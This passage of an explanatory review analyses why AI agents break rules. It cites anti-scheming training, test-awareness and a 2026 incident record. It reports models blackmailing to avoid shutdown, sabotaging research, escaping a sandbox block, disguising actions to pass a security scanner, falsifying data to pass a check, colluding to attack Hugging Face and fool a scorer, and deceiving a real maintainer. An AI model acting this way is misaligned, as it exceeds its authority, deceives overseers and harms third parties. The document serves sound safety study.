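The clearest sign of an override came when the researchers gave a trained model much more reinforcement learning on coding, using over 100 times the computation of the original anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, still far below the rate before anti-scheming training. The model cited the principles in 65.8 per cent of cases, down from 81.5. In several transcripts, it wrote that being covert was bad but that it was prioritising solving the task. This fits the idea that the drive to finish tasks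 outweighed the constraint, because the model had learned the constraint and still mentioned it, while the drive had presumably grown stronger. However, the evidence is limited, since the increase was only half a percentage point and Hobbhahn warned that the models' reasoning often doesn't explain their actions.

The researchers also trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5 (which, as far as Hobbhahn knew, didn't exist yet) and then gave it the anti-scheming training. It became much less likely to attempt sabotage, and when it did, it was usually open about it. In one transcript, the model reasoned that its principles ruled out covert sabotage, announced that it would sabotage GPT-5, did so, and emailed people to tell them. Hobbhahn counted this openness as an improvement, because people can respond to sabotage they know about. But the transcript also shows how a model can obey a constraint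 against deception and still carry out the sabotage.

### When a model notices the test

A model could also have passed these tests by learning to be honest whenever it suspected it was being tested. Before the anti-scheming training, o3 wrote in its reasoning in about 2 per cent of cases that it was probably in a test of its honesty or alignment, compared with about 5 per cent afterwards. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all the extra cases, they would explain only about 3 of the 12.6 percentage points by which its rate of covert action fell. But this estimate leaves out any cases in which o3 recognised a test without writing that it had.

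The researchers edited the models' reasoning to test whether suspicion affected behaviour. Removing all signs of suspicion raised the rate of covert action from 13 to 24 per cent, while adding suspicion to reasoning that had none lowered it from 24 to 18 per cent. (Hobbhahn's wording is unclear here, but his conclusion makes sense only if these are rates of covert action.) Some of the models' apparent honesty in tests may therefore be a response to being watched, as it would be in an office agent that had learned to avoid flags.

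The problem seems to grow with ordinary training. Over a long run of reinforcement learning, an internal OpenAI model with no safety training went from stating a suspicion that it was being tested in 2 per cent of cases to doing so in 20.6 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 54 per cent on the same strict measure. Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust the results for that model, because he couldn't tell whether it was only giving answers that would pass the test.

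### From chat to agent tasks

Anthropic found that a constraint that worked in conversation sometimes failed in agent tasks. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models used chats without tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mainly talked to. But when the new models acted as agents in fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged research.

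Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, describes a scaled-down version of the company's alignment training on a smaller model. As training continued, the rate of misaligned behaviour in agent tasks fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model behaved badly because its safety training hadn't covered such situations, not because later training had encouraged it. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in that story to behave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its constraints seem to have been tied partly to the character it had learned to play. Scores on the agent tests improved faster when the chat training included descriptions of tools, even though the model never needed the tools.

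These results suggest that the constraint hadn't generalised, and that the planner didn't defeat it. The models' own explanations make this less clear. In one, the model called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and then put its assigned goal first, so it had recognised the objection. But a model can have learned that people object to blackmail and still lack a trained constraint that gives the objection any weight. To show an override, the researchers would have needed to establish that the constraint worked in agent tasks, and then that better planning or a stronger goal made it fail.

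### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests, but this had surprisingly little effect. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better, as did conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma.

| Examples added to training | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
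|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The AI resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| The AI resists and explains its values | About 3% |
| The AI advises a user about a dilemma | About 1% |

The advice conversations were the least similar to the tests, yet 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data matched the result of 85 million tokens of the temptation examples with explanations. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution Anthropic had written for it, the rate was 19 per cent.

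Training a model on scenarios close to the test can also make its score misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations further from its training. Low blackmail rates don't rule out other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) documents four other kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

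In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models the reasons for a behaviour before training the behaviour itself. They first trained each model on invented documents about its model spec, the text in which a developer sets out how a model should behave, and then on examples of good conduct. In a simple demonstration, they gave two copies of Llama 3.1-8B documents that explained the same tastes in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie, in different ways. One copy's documents attributed the tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same statements expressing those tastes. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

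Models trained on the same examples learned different values, as expected if the examples were consistent with both. The experiment also shows that developers can influence which value a model learns without changing the examples.

The method also worked on agent tasks, although the examples of good conduct were all single-turn conversations. Li and colleagues tested models as company email agents that could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. They compared their method with training only on examples that included reasoning, an approach similar to the first stage of the anti-scheming training.

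| Model | Misaligned at first | After examples with reasoning | After documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With enough examples, reasoning alone caught up in Qwen3-32B, so in that model the documents may mainly have reduced the number of examples needed.

They also compared three specs: one that only listed five rules, one that explained the rules, and one that divided them into more detailed rules. Models trained on the bare list sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20 per cent with the bare list, 12 per cent with the more detailed rules, and 2 per cent with the explanations.

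Reinterpreting a rule is a bad case of replacing it with an inferred purpose. Explaining what the rules were for made this rarer, although Ruthenis's account might lead one to expect the opposite. However, the harmful actions in these tests went against both the rules and their purposes. Testing whether a model follows a rule or its purpose would require a case like the private folder that holds only sales figures, where the rule applies but its purpose doesn't.

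*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes a little closer, testing harmless requests that look harmful. Models that had seen examples giving only the reasons for refusing were less likely to refuse these requests by mistake. They may have learned what the constraint was for and stopped applying it where it wasn't needed. But models refused more when the examples also contained a statement of refusal, so leaving out that statement may explain at least part of the difference.

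### Tasks that cannot be finished within the rules

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, increased the pressure to finish a task while keeping the task and its rules the same. This is close to the test suggested by the pruning experiment. None of their three tasks could be completed without breaking a documented rule. In one, an agent had to bring a store of records under a size limit, but the store would still be over the limit even if the agent deleted every record it was allowed to, because the rest were under a legal hold. The agent could always stop and report the problem.

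To make the agent more persistent, the researchers told it not to leave the task unfinished and reminded it up to six times to keep going when it tried to stop. Across four models, the violation rate rose from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent. The one commercial model's rate rose from zero to 27.1 per cent.

The user's behaviour also mattered. The researchers tested all four models with scripted users while keeping the pressure to persist, and pooled the results for the three open-weight models.

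| Situation | Violations in the three open models |
|---|---|
| No added pressure, no user | 38.9% |
| Added pressure, no user | 68.8% |
| Added pressure, user says they trust the agent | 65.3% |
| Added pressure, user asks the agent to justify its actions | 41.7% |

The agent's push to finish seems to have outweighed the rule, since the same rule failed more often when that push was stronger. Most of the increase disappeared when a user asked questions, so the models had not lost the ability to follow the rule. But an agent that stops early may never have to choose between finishing and following the rule, so some of the violations could come from extra opportunities rather than a weaker constraint. Lee and colleagues also point out that developers train models to put a user's instructions above text in documents, to protect them from malicious text. The safety rule in these tasks was in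 a document, so a model that broke it may have been applying that trained priority in a case where another should have taken precedence.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. They put the rules in the system prompt, where developers normally put their own instructions. Violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20.

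In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. Minimax-M2.7 ran the eligibility check, decided without evidence that the other 25 results were probably data entry errors, and replaced them all in a single command with numbers that passed. The check then reported no violation, so the plan avoided triggering the constraint, although the model also relied on an excuse for changing the data.

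Each scenario had one version that stated a desirable target and another that told the agent to make sure it met the target. If the constraint acted as a penalty, violations should have been more common in the second version. They were more common in eight models and less common in three, and Claude Opus 4.7 had none in either version. Each version had at most 40 runs per model, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

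Violation rates didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. The rate was 28.8 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and 36.2 per cent for the larger gpt-oss-120b, but it was lower for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview than for Qwen3.6-27B. Between model generations, the rate rose in four families and fell in five. These comparisons don't clearly support the prediction that a better planner will find more ways around its rules, though the models also differed in their training.

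When asked afterwards, models often recognised that their own actions were unethical. This doesn't show that the constraint was active when they acted, because Millidge argues that judging may be easier than doing.

An agent may also lose track of a rule during a long task. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents drifted from their safety limits in long travel-planning tasks even when the researchers added no pressure. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on 4,416 trials. If "omission constraints" are prohibitions, such as a rule against opening private folders, then prohibitions are the rules that lose their effect. An agent that had lost track of a rule would commit the same violation as one whose planner had outweighed it. Repeating the rule just before the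 agent acts would help to distinguish the two causes, because a reminder should restore a forgotten rule but have much less effect on one that the agent had considered and rejected.

### Whether more reasoning helps

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made language models more honest, across several model families and sizes. The models faced moral dilemmas in which telling the truth had a downside, and the experiments varied how large it was. Earlier studies had found that people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. If a planner replaces constraints by working out what they are for, more time to think should make a model break them more often, but for honesty the opposite happened.

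The models' written reasoning often predicted their final behaviour poorly, so the arguments in it don't seem to be what made them more honest. Yuan and colleagues propose that honest responses are more stable in the model's internal representations than dishonest ones, so a longer chain of reasoning tends to drift back to them. If so, reasoning helps because honesty is already the default, and it might not help with a constraint that training had barely established.

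The kind of reasoning that training rewards also affects whether constraints hold. Yong and Bach (*Self-Jailbreaking*, 2025) found that training a model to reason about harmless subjects such as mathematics can weaken its refusals, even though it still recognises harmful requests. They also found that adding a small amount of safety reasoning restores the refusals. The anti-scheming training, by contrast, taught models to reason about written principles and cut covert action about thirtyfold.

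A model can also use its reasoning to justify breaking a rule. Hobbhahn noticed that before the anti-scheming training, o3 sometimes recognised that it wasn't supposed to lie, then argued that its situation was a special case. He suspected that reinforcement learning rewards some of this motivated reasoning when it rewards finished tasks, but he hadn't tested the idea in detail. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) likewise argues that agents under pressure use their reasoning to justify breaking rules. If either account is right, longer reasoning could make an override more likely in tasks that an agent can finish only by breaking a rule.

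To make agents' reasons explicit, Lee and colleagues asked three models to keep notes on what they were doing, why, and what each decision was based on. With no user present, the notes instruction lowered the violation rate from 51.4 to 35.4 per cent, still above the 25 per cent seen when a user questioned the models. The commercial model broke the rules in 2.1 per cent of runs whether it was told to keep notes or questioned by a user. gpt-oss-20b always kept notes when asked, but it broke the rules in 54.2 per cent of runs both with and without the instruction.

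## What AI agents did in safety tests and in use, 2025 and 2026

In these experiments, the researchers chose a rule and built a task that gave an agent an incentive to break it. In the summer of 2026, agents broke limits that nobody had set out to test. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed cases in which agents given a task did things their operators had not permitted.

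Each case has several possible explanations. One is an override, in which the agent knew a constraint applied but gave more weight to the task. The others don't involve an override. Training may never have taught the agent the constraint, or the agent may not have recognised that it applied. The agent may have thought it was in a simulation where nobody could be hurt, or the testers may have set up the test wrongly.

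### A result posted in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which staff used internally under monitoring. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest instructs entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model's environment was designed to block posting there, but the model spent an hour finding a way out and then posted its results on GitHub. Other entrants had already used its method by the time OpenAI withdrew the post.

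The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the one in a document instead of the one from its operators. It may also have lost track of the instruction about Slack. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. But neither explanation accounts for why the model spent an hour getting past the block, which it kept running into.

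In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner stopped it, it disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. It explained this both to the user and in its reasoning, so it had recognised the safeguard. But this doesn't show that the task outweighed a constraint, because a model that had never learned to respect scanners would treat one as a technical fault to fix.

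Earlier models had stopped when they met such blocks. OpenAI says that they were less persistent and didn't find a way out, so their stopping is weak evidence that they had a constraint against leaving. Suppose a model with no such constraint has a 2 per cent chance of finding a gap in each minute of trying. It will get out about 10 per cent of the time if it gives up after 5 minutes, and about 70 per cent of the time if it continues for an hour.

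OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further and added a monitor that follows its work from start to finish. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. Because it changed the training and the monitoring together, this record can't show how much the model's own constraints improved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case occurred in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine records at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that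 hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent was told to break into a test program using one specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The benchmark's developers say that about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into this way. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

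Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without using the flaw. They held back from submitting them because they believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI hadn't included any such check, so the answers would have earned full marks. The agents instead spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. (An AI system sorted these motives, and the investigators didn't check its work in detail.)

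The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some constraints still had an effect. One agent refused to take part. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but decided against it on ethical grounds, though it continued the rest of the attack. A third proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. Agents with no relevant constraints would probably not have held back in these ways, so the case supports the view that the task outweighed a constraint in at least some agents. But such concerns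 rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did.

The agents also seem to have replaced a rule with the wrong purpose. They treated "use only the specified flaw" as if it meant "appear to have used the specified flaw", much as the third office agent hid a leak from its reviewers. If a planner worked this out afresh, it is odd that the agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but ignored their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also read. OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, so Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading it. The behaviour may therefore have been partly a trained habit, though the agents could also have got the idea from the benchmark's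 published description.

Cooperation may also have been a trained habit. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of these agents thought they had little chance left, but other agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own task. One researcher noted that training had rewarded collaboration between agents in certain cases, so the agents may have carried a useful habit over to a message board that nobody had approved.

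### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of which targeted real people. The figures below are calculated from AISI's counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
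|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one effort by a Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people to vouch for the code and pressured one of the project's maintainers. When someone warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

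Mistakes in the set-up explain part of what happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But in others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge within that scope and still went outside it.

AISI also says that it hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people or to limit how they used the internet. Until then, it hadn't been clear that a model with alignment training needed such instructions. OpenAI's account of the test notes that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. Both accounts can be true. An agent that treated the list of permitted targets as complete would have left the software project alone, but one that attacked anything not explicitly banned might not have. Arbital recommended approved lists because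 bans don't rule out actions they fail to mention.

The agent may also not have realised that its targets were real people. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which says it is uncertain how far the model recognised this. The agent appeared to believe that the software project was connected to the challenge. If so, it may have regarded the invented identities as part of an exercise that had told it to attack. Its attempt to hide what it had done does not show that it knew the targets were real, because an agent could do the same within a simulation. AISI describes the evidence on this point as mixed.

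Willison found the attacks unsurprising, since AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The term suggests an agent that fulfils a request without keeping to limits the requester took for granted. The published record fits that description, or an agent's mistake about what was real, at least as well as it fits an internal optimiser overriding the agent's heuristics.

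Anthropic's disclosure is even harder to interpret. The Record reports that the company's models compromised three real organisations during tests in which someone had left internet access open by mistake. If the models mistook those organisations for test targets, they could have compromised them without overriding any of the models' heuristics.

### Mixed results for a newer model

In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI simulated over 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

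OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, it measures whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48.2 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites outside evaluations, described in OpenAI's system card, in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on maintainers of open-source software.

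Astra may have learned a constraint that covers situations like the Hugging Face incident but not the different kind of attack used in the outside evaluations. It may also have recognised that OpenAI was testing it, and OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what it can conclude from its results.

Comparisons between models can also mislead if a test counts only completed attacks. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40 per cent of runs, but the weaker one succeeds in 25 per cent of its attempts and the stronger one in 90 per cent. The test would record attacks in 10 per cent of the weaker model's runs and 36 per cent of the stronger model's. The stronger model would be more dangerous, but its constraint would be no weaker, which the test could show only by counting failed attempts as well.

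### Why the rates are hard to use

These incidents show that capable agents sometimes exceed their limits while doing ordinary assigned tasks, but they don't show how often this happens in general. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but that figure depends on how many runs each model had. If each model's rate had stayed the same, about 26 runs would have included such actions had all 122 used Mythos 5, compared with three or four had they all used Sol.

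The choice of what to count matters even more in the Hugging Face case. About 700 agents joined the attack, or about 58 per cent of those on the message board. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so if the total was 20,000, only 3.5 per cent joined. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, so these were not 700 independent failures. Most of the agents might never have found a way in on their own.

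AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and actions. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without them in the Hugging Face case, and Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The rates are therefore a poor guide to what the public versions of these models would do. They are more useful for judging the models' own constraints, because when a filter stops an agent, we can't tell whether the agent would have stopped itself.

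Organisations also choose what to disclose. OpenAI's account of its long-running model gives examples but no total number of runs, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the model exceeded its limits. OpenAI chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and could remove non-public information from their report. Agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover this. Dramatic incidents may be more likely than minor ones to become public, which would make agents look worse than they are. Some incidents also go unnoticed, which makes agents look better. AISI discovered its own case only because its security team spotted unusual data transfers, and it is now checking past tests for others.

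Selective disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies, because one that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will seem to have worse agents than one that doesn't look. A commenter on the forum version of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Wijk and colleagues, who wrote the report, were concerned that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators. They say this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their main conclusions.

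### Whether a planner caused the violations

The agents in the Hugging Face incident planned their work. They assigned tasks to one another and ran experiments over several days. But they did much of this in writing, so it doesn't show that their networks contained an internal planner. It also doesn't show that planning made their constraints fail, because an agent with no effective constraint against hacking would also plan its attack.

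The agents' written reasoning can't settle this, because it may not reflect what drove their decisions. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked, although all the examples the investigators found were small tests.

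Training could have produced the behaviour directly, without a planner that later reinterpreted the rules. If an agent had earned points in training by cheating on impossible tasks, gradient descent would have strengthened whatever led it to cheat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. That question was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had also deactivated the research model, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't rerun it with a solvable task, or with less room to reason, to see whether it would still join the attack.
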